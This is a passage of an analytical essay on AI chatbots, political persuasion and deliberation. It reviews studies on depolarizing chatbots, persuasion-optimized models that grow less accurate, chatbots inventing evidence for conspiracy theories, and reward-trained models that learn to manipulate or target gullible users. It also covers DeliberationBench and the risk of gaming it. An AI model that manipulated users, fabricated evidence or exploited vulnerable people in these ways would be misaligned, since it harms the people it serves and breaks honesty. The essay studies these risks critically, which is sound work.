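Three papers published in 2026 help to separate the effects of asking questions from those of disagreeing. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 1,035 people talk to a chatbot. For some, it argued against the political view on which they were most polarized. One version argued firmly, while a more receptive version acknowledged other views and asked questions. Both left people with less extreme positions than a chat about something unrelated. The two versions differed only in manner, and the receptive one did more to make people warmer towards those who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their own knowledge and more willing to have such conversations again.

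That last result is encouraging for companies, which might otherwise expect disagreement to drive users away. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found a pattern less convenient for companies in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They gave 1,983 people a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers expected the conversations to help most when they broke the usual link between party and opinion.

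Compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 5.3 points, mostly because they warmed to the other side. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, mostly because they cooled towards their own side. Nobody's policy views changed much. But people found these conversations less satisfying, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later.

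The experiment also shows that poor evidence can narrow the gap. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot from the other party came to think that party's real supporters were about 11 points closer to them on the issue. They had learned nothing about those supporters, because the researchers had assigned the chatbot's party and opinion at random. If the shopkeeper's chatbot played a cyclist who hated the street closure, she might feel better about cyclists for a reason that wasn't true. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a tool for studying the mechanism, not as a treatment for polarization.

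In a common classroom exercise, students argue for the side they oppose. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this approach with 527 people, most of whom debated a chatbot while 58 wrote an essay alone. Right after the debate, polarization had fallen more among people who argued for their own view than among those who argued against it. The people who debated for their own view also reported understanding the other side's perspective much better than those who wrote an essay for their own view, by 0.74 standard deviations.

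Among people who argued against their own view, those who debated a chatbot understood the other side less well than those who wrote essays, by 0.53 standard deviations. A likely reason is that the chatbot argued the opposite side, so these people spent the session listening to a defence of what they already believed. The essay groups were very small, so all of these figures are uncertain. People who argued for their own view with a chatbot also ended up supporting democratic norms less than those who did so in an essay. Zhu and colleagues found no general advantage of talking to an AI over writing alone.

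### Whether moderation is a good measure

Several of these studies count it as a success when someone with an extreme position moves towards the middle. This has some merit, because many people who choose the end of a scale have hardly thought about the question, and people who know the objections to a view often hold it less firmly. Groups that must live under the same law also need some members who will compromise.

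But an extreme position is not necessarily mistaken. In the nineteenth century, wanting to abolish slavery at once was an extreme position, and a chatbot that talked someone out of it and into a gradual approach would have scored well on this measure. In Dallas, Democrats moved further from the middle on refugees after hearing the other side. The shopkeeper also became more opposed to the street closure once she understood it, and a Socratic chatbot that had led her to that view would have failed on the same measure.

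A chatbot can also easily make people's views more moderate without getting them to reason. It could make people feel foolish for being certain, or imply that most people are in the middle, and they would move the slider in the same direction as people who had found a good objection. The risk grows if a company trains the chatbot to produce moderation, since it would then learn to do whatever moves the slider. Sætra argues in Communications of the ACM that technology might be able to optimize the search for consensus but cannot by itself optimize deliberation. Likewise, technology might be able to optimize the search for a middle position, but that would not by itself optimize deliberation.

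Certainty is a better target than position if researchers have something to compare it with. For the factual claims behind an issue, such as how many crimes involve a legally bought gun, researchers could ask people how confident they are and check whether that confidence matches how often they are right. For the values at stake, researchers could use the test suggested for the Habermas Machine, in which people state the other side's case and that side judges it.

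Researchers could also look at people who start in the middle. Someone at 0 on the scale from −5 to +5 may have weighed both sides or may never have thought about the issue. If the chatbot's questions help people examine their reasons, some of those who start at 0 should find that they have good reasons to favour one side and move away from the middle. If almost everyone drifts towards 0 wherever they begin, the chatbot is probably teaching them that the middle is the right position.

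## What happens when chatbots are trained to change minds

A company that rewarded a chatbot for making its users more moderate, or fonder of the other party, would be training it to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained chatbots to persuade so they could study what makes them persuasive (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

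### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Participants rated their agreement with statements of political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one position, and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested. Participants could stop after two turns, but they continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

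In the UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of about three points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but most studies are too small to detect a three-point difference.

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will move the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The Habermas Machine also chooses among drafts, but it picks the one people are predicted to endorse most. Selecting for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, in line with the largest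 gain the researchers report for post-training, 51%. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained much less, an average of 0.6 points.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the user's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction, and so was deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on listening and personal stories.

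Giving the models information about the user increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to the individual. Across all models, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added more than twice that.

### More claims and less accuracy

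The persuasive chatbots made more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across conditions. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, a fairly lenient standard that 81% of them met. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

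| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Llama models trained to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Ten times the computing power, with the same later training | +1.8 | Larger models more accurate |

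The first three rows show the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The last row is an exception, since larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when they all received the same later training. So persuasion can increase without a loss of accuracy, but the cheapest ways of increasing it made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

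The study can't establish that the number of claims causes the persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions and training, which may also change much else about a conversation, such as how expert the chatbot sounds. It also can't settle whether false claims persuade people or are just a by-product of making so many claims. A large Llama model told to fabricate information became no more persuasive, which is some evidence that they are a by-product. The evidence is weak, though, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

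### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts more directly in four experiments with about 6,500 people. In three of them, each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that promoted one candidate in a national election. The shift towards that candidate, on a 100-point scale, was about 2.9 points in the 2024 US presidential election, 10 in Canada's 2025 federal election and 9.9 in Poland's 2025 presidential election. The US effect may be smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Donald Trump years before. In the fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, a chatbot arguing in favour moved strong opponents by nearly 15 points.

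In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. This reduced their persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, which is better evidence that facts matter than counting claims is. Telling the chatbots not to tailor their arguments made no significant difference. But an analysis of the transcripts had found that both facts and tailoring strongly predicted persuasion, so transcripts can be a poor guide to what changes minds.

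The claims were mostly accurate, with a median score of 90 out of 100. But chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those promoting left-leaning ones in all three countries and with all 12 models tested. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A company that used chatbots to explain each party's case to the other side might therefore misinform Democrats about the Republican case more than it misinformed Republicans about the Democratic case.

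### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A year earlier, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had reported a more hopeful result. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over several turns. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims examined as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

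In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained errors. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, found that the effect persisted in most of the variations of the conversation that the researchers tested.

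The method also works when few facts are available, though less well. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who believed conspiracy theories in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, talking with a chatbot about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with talking about something else. It also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the chatbot relied less on evidence, and more on urging caution and asking questions, than it did with older theories.

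But the same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and no more biased.

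When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it became less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by only 4.6 points, but it could still debunk them about as well as before. The share of its claims that were false when it promoted a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. This suggests that honesty can constrain persuasion. But even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. The researchers call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression.

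A rule against false claims would probably restrain a chatbot less in ordinary politics than on conspiracy theories. The researchers checked the conspiracy theories and found 91% of them false, so a chatbot limited to true claims soon runs out of evidence for them, while it can find plenty of true facts to support either higher or lower taxes.

Newer models behaved very differently when they were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

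### Chatbots that speak for the other party

Some researchers have tested whether chatbots can reduce partisan dislike. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,960 US partisans, using chatbots that answered as a typical member of the other party. In one experiment, 500 people talked to a chatbot for ten minutes to learn what the other side thought about the environment. Democrats had assumed that the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican was mildly in favour. After the conversation, participants estimated their opponents' views more accurately and felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards them. The participants whose estimates improved most also showed the largest increase in warmth.

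That experiment had no control group. Another experiment compared Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot with Democrats who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot. The first group ended up 9.75 degrees warmer towards Republicans than the second. Conversations with opponents contained more information that contradicted stereotypes. The researchers think this information was the main cause of the difference, but they didn't vary it separately.

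The chatbots did not accurately represent their own parties' views. On a five-point scale of support for green buying, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. Most Democrats' estimates of Republican support had been even further off, so the chatbot still made them more accurate. But it could have made a Democrat who already knew the right answer less accurate.

### How long the effects last, and who would volunteer

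Changes in political opinion seem to last longer than changes in warmth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the US effect remained after roughly six weeks. But a week after talking to the Republican chatbot, Democrats were only about one degree warmer than the control group, a difference that chance could explain. A second analysis, better suited to the many ratings near zero, estimated that about a fifth of the original increase in warmth remained.

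The newer work on conspiracy theories also gives mixed results on how long the effects last. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, participants were no less likely than the control group to believe conspiracy theories about a church shooting, but they scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

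One finding suggests that false information from a chatbot can have a lasting effect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, only one effect lasted a month. People whose chatbot had posed as a dissenting member of their own party still thought their party's supporters were further from them on the issue, although the dissenter was fictional.

All of this evidence comes from people who signed up for studies. Nature Asia notes that voters in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations full of facts. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance by offering people a choice between talking about immigration for three minutes and spending some time contemplating their own death. On average, people found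 talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as about ten minutes of contemplating death, and talking to a chatbot as unpleasant as about five.

The same team also found a small effect on behaviour. After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent instead of contemplating death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. This effect matters more for deliberation than a few degrees of warmth, because it puts people in contact with someone who can answer back.

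### Two chatbots and the same five points

Suppose Maria, a Democrat, rates Republicans 20 on the feeling thermometer and assumes they oppose green products. One chatbot tells her, truthfully, that Republicans lean slightly in favour of these products. Another tells her that Republican volunteers replanted a burnt forest near her town, which never happened. After either conversation, she rates Republicans 25. If the reward is the increase in her rating, both chatbots receive 5.

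Training would then favour whichever kind of answer changes opinions more. If the chatbot drafts a true answer and an invented one, and the reward model predicts an opinion change of 5 for the true one and 6 for the invented one, the chatbot will send the invented one. This can happen without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model only had to predict changes in opinion, but using it made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

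The designer could subtract 2 points for each false claim. The invented story would then score 4, and the true answer would win. But a third draft might list several environmental laws that Republicans had sponsored and leave out the ones they had repealed. With a predicted gain of 6 and no false claims, it would beat the true answer, which scores 5. Fact-checking each claim would catch the invented story but not the omission.

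A better test would measure what Maria now believes. The designer could ask her to estimate Republicans' views on several questions and compare her answers with a survey of real Republicans, as Lira Luttges and colleagues did. The designer could also correct any false claims, supply the missing facts and ask for her rating again. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, corrections more than reversed the effect of misleading conversations but preserved the effect of debunking ones. If Maria's five degrees came from accurate information, most of them should remain. Someone would still have to decide which missing facts she needed, and Democrats and Republicans would probably choose different ones.

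## DeliberationBench: telling informed change from manipulation

Fact-checking can't solve the problem in Maria's case, because a chatbot can steer her with true facts alone. Designers can't eliminate influence either, because a ranker has to put some post first, and a chatbot answering a question about taxes has to mention some facts and leave out others. They therefore need a way to tell informed change from manipulation.

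Deliberate influence can be wrong even if some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into people, and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The accidental bumps don't excuse the shove. Similarly, a company that has to put posts in some order isn't free to order them so that its favourite candidate wins.

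### What counts as manipulation

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Taken literally, this definition covers almost nothing, since even the victim of a guilt trip thinks about what to do. If it is broadened to include every influence that isn't rational, then graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation too.

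Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and the person doesn't know and couldn't easily find out. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that these are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence, and that people who notice an influence can allow for it. The first claim is doubtful when a teenager nags for a new phone, because the teenager isn't trying to hide anything.

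In a third account, the philosopher Joel Rudinow says that manipulators deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. This account covers both the lie and the nagging, but doesn't explain what they have in common.

The accounts give different verdicts on the systems described so far:

| Account | Feed that demotes hostile posts | Flattering chatbot | Socratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly: users can't assess posts they never see | Not literally: users think about what it tells them | No: it asks for reasons |
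| Hidden influence | Yes, unless users know about the reordering | Yes: many users call it objective | Only if it hides an aim, such as moderation |
| Exploiting weakness | Probably not | Yes: the wish for approval | Possibly, if users defer to it as an authority |

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or misdirects a person's reasoning. The definition includes "misdirects" to cover cases like flattery, where a chatbot's user still reasons, but from a false impression of how good her case is.

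All this is harder to apply to software, which may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever makes people stay longest. It could settle on a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence exerted without regard for whether it shows people any reasons. An engagement ranker fits this definition, because its score doesn't depend on whether a post gives reasons. The simple bridging formula has no term for reasons either, so a ranker can fail Klenk's test even if its designer had good intentions.

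*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are probably the easiest to examine in an AI system, because engineers choose what to reward.

### When changing the person pays

A system that earns its reward from people's later approval can do better by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. If it then stops, he returns to his original state. At each step, Bob rates what the system does according to the state he is in:

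| Bob's current state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Over one step, doing nothing yields a rating of 10, while showing Bob conspiracy theories yields −100. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20, while showing them both times totals 0, because the second showing yields 100. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30, while showing them every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes Bob's total rating over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even if nobody intends it.

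One remedy is to count only the ratings of the original Bob, who would score three rounds of conspiracy theories at −300. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, the system would keep him one under this rule, even if he later begins to doubt. Counting only his final opinion is worse, because once he is a believer, he rates three rounds at 300 in retrospect, and even a single round at 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this last rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

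Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but not someone who clicks on a lurid headline and regrets it later, because the system is rewarded as soon as they click. A longer horizon would let the system learn that such headlines reduce the reader's trust in it.

The same table fits Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to tell her to exercise, but after exercising, she is glad she did and wants more reminders. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but object to influencing Bob, even though their numbers are identical. The same numbers could describe a partisan who hates seeing opponents' posts but wants more of them after a month of a bridging feed. Her ratings can't show whether she learned to value disagreement or the feed wore down a preference she was entitled to keep.

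Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, under which the system acts only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This rule protects Bob, but it stops Diana's trainer from acting because Diana objects when she is tired. They compare eight objectives and find that each either can lead to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would discover such strategies in training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and tended to rate the chatbot's later answers higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users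 more likely to go ahead.

In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving well with everyone else. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual.

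The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, and they call the smoking setting unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to find and target exploitable users, but not how often this happens in practice. It also suggests that average scores can hide manipulation, since a chatbot could treat 98% of people well and still manipulate the rest.

### Using Deliberative Polls as the standard

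If ratings can't separate informed change from manipulation, a designer could compare how users' opinions change with how opinions change in a fair process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls for this comparison, because participants get balanced information and hear from people who disagree. Democrats and Republicans might accept a Deliberative Poll as a fair way to change one's mind, even if they never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes.

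The benchmark takes 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine come from the America in One Room events and cover taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 come from Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI and are about how chatbots should behave.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, mostly from 0 to 10, had a conversation with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models, all since superseded, were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. About three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The researchers told the models not to reveal their names but did not instruct them to persuade.

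For each proposal, the researchers calculated the average change in opinion after the conversations and compared it with the average change in the original poll. The score is the correlation between the two lists of changes, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With invented numbers for three proposals:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Correlation with poll |
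|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | |
| Chatbot A | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Chatbot B | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1 |

Chatbot A moves people only a fifth as far as the poll did and still gets a perfect score. Chatbot B also gets a perfect score, although it increases support for every proposal, including the one that lost support in the poll. A correlation measures whether a chatbot moves people more on the proposals where deliberation also moved them more, but not whether it moves them by the right amount or always in the right direction.

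### What the conversations changed

The conversations averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of participants said talking to the chatbot had changed their views. Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots.

The 0.94 counts changes in either direction, including the ordinary variation when people answer the same question twice, whereas the similar-looking 9.4 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they told chatbots to persuade is a net shift in one direction. If half the participants moved up a point and half moved down a point, the average size of the change would be 1 point, but the net shift would be zero. Hewitt and colleagues describe the influence they found as modest compared with that of chatbots told to persuade.

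The average shifts were positively correlated with those in the polls. If there were no link, a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for those about chatbots. The link also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The researchers found no such link in the control group, who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and not just using a chatbot. However, the control group was only a third as large, so a weak link there would have been harder to detect.

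The researchers found no reliable difference between the six models' effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. This is useful evidence that how much users enjoy a chatbot is a poor predictor of how much it influences them. It is weaker evidence that the models influence people equally, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A company could not use this experiment to rule out a problem with its own model on a particular topic.

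The chatbots did not bring opinions closer together, which is an important effect of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group.

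A chatbot can match a poll's average shift and still leave the parties as far apart as before. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans start at 8 and 4 on a proposal. After a poll they are at 8 and 5, and after talking to a chatbot they are at 8.5 and 4.5. The average rises from 6 to 6.5 in both cases, but only the poll narrows the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot tells people what they want to hear more than a political opponent does. They didn't test this, and the gap could also remain because people had no opponent to talk to or because the conversations were short.

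### Whether resemblance is enough

Hewitt and colleagues infer from these results that the chatbots' influence is probably broadly desirable. The inference is somewhat persuasive, because a chatbot that pushed opinions at random, or in whatever direction suited its maker, would be unlikely to match four separate polls on dozens of proposals.

But people can reach the same opinion for bad reasons. One of the 65 proposals is the government savings bond for every newborn, which Democrats at the Dallas weekend turned against. Suppose one chatbot explains what the bonds would cost and what else the money could pay for, while another falsely claims that the government would fund them by ending free school lunches. If both reduce support for the bonds, both match the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar changes in opinion don't prove similar mechanisms, and offer the match only as initial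 evidence in a chatbot's favour.

A shared political slant could also produce a match. Participants in the 2019 and 2021 polls moved left on many issues, and the Financial Times analysis found that several chatbots also nudge people to the left. A left-leaning chatbot might therefore shift opinions on climate policy the way deliberation does without offering any good reasons. Proposals like the savings bond provide some protection against this, because deliberation reduced support for that government programme. The benchmark would be more convincing with more proposals of that kind.

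The polls are also an imperfect standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose what goes into the briefing materials without a point of view. The participants in the polls and in the chatbot study came from different sources and answered in different years. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the 2019 poll, and they expect some of the remaining proposals to need new polls soon. All the data come from the United States.

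Sometimes a chatbot may do better than the poll. If a new study found that nuclear plants were much cheaper than the briefing materials had assumed, a chatbot that told people so might shift their views on nuclear power further than the poll did, or shift their views on a rival energy source in the opposite direction. Its score would then fall even though its information was accurate. Hewitt and colleagues say researchers should examine large differences one at a time instead of treating each as a fault. They single out differences that benefit the chatbot's maker. For example, a company could profit if its chatbot made users more comfortable with one proposal, which would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them.

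The most serious problem would arise if a company trained a chatbot to score well on the benchmark. The chatbot could learn that savings bonds are supposed to lose support and argue against them to everyone, whatever each person's reasons for favouring them. Its reward would again depend on people's later attitudes, as in Bob's case, and the poll would make the steering look legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody should use the benchmark as a training target. But a company that repeatedly tests new versions and releases the one with the highest score would apply the same pressure more slowly. Pollsters could reduce the risk by keeping some results secret until after a model's release.

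### Measuring the process

DeliberationBench takes its standard from a fair process but measures only an outcome, the change in people's opinions. Other tests examine what happens in the conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue for testing both the conversation and its outcome. In their view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to subvert their judgment. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

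Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. A chatbot based on Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, then told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

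Another language model checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both chatbots changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the chatbots. In the health experiments, however, the chatbot told to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the other.

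Counts of manipulative tactics and measures of influence therefore aren't interchangeable. A company that tracked only changes in policy opinions would have rated the two chatbots about the same, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other. If it counted only these eight tactics, it would miss a chatbot that persuades people by carefully selecting true facts.

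Disclosure is a simpler safeguard, but it may be a weak one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an online shopping experiment in which 22.4% of people chose a sponsored product when an ordinary search page displayed such products prominently. The share was 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first and 61.2% when it actively promoted them. Labels modelled on existing rules for online shops did not seem to help shoppers notice the persuasion. A notice that a chatbot has been built to reduce polarization might not help people much either, especially if it doesn't explain how the chatbot tries to do this.

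Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with Deliberative Polls | A chatbot that moves opinion unlike informed discussion | Bad reasons that lead to the same opinion |
| Accuracy of claims | Invented evidence | Relevant facts left out |
| Manipulative tactics | Fear, guilt and false urgency | Tactics not on the list |
| Disclosure | Undeclared sponsors or aims | Influence that works on people who know about it |
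| Balance | One-sided arguments | Weak arguments chosen to represent one side |
| Restating the opposing case | Agreement or warmth without understanding | Unfair pressure on people who do understand |

Balance is harder to judge than accuracy, because someone has to decide which arguments deserve space. Giving equal time to a well-supported claim and a baseless one would mislead people. A company could ask panels of opposing experts, like those that check the briefings for Deliberative Polls, to review a sample of its chatbot's conversations.

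Asking people to restate the opposing case, and letting opponents judge the result, has an advantage over the other outcome measures because people can pass whichever side they end up on. A chatbot rewarded for the shopkeeper's success would gain nothing by changing her vote on closing her street or making her more moderate. It could still help her pass by giving her a paragraph to memorize, so researchers should test her some days later, without the chatbot, and include an objection she hasn't seen before.

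The test also wouldn't show whether the chatbot had frightened or flattered her. Researchers could find out more by applying several measures to the same conversations. Hewitt and colleagues' study would be a good place to start, since researchers could compare its participants' messages and ratings with the accuracy and balance of the chatbots' statements. If the match with the polls were strongest in the accurate and balanced conversations, that would suggest people had responded to good reasons. If it were just as strong in the misleading ones, the match would be poor evidence of informed change.

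## Paternalism and legitimacy: who may choose the objective

Even with a perfect test for manipulation, someone would have to decide that a feed or chatbot should aim at deliberation. Critics object that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's choices for their own good, and that it is illegitimate, because nobody has authorized a company or a research team to impose the objective, even if it is a good one. Answering one objection may not answer the other. An elected parliament can still be paternalistic, and a company nobody elected can lack legitimacy even when it gives people exactly what they ask for.

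The paternalism objection runs as follows:

1. People choose what they engage with, so a feed ranked by engagement gives them what they want.
2. Overriding people's choices, for their own good or for society's, needs a justification.
3. The designers of feeds and chatbots don't have one.
4. So they should not replace engagement with deliberation.

### Whether clicks show what people want

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, defends personalized feeds partly because they give people what they like. He argues that a California law restricting such feeds makes it harder for minors to find "lawful content they seemingly enjoy". The qualifier "seemingly" is appropriate because people often look at things they would rather not have seen.

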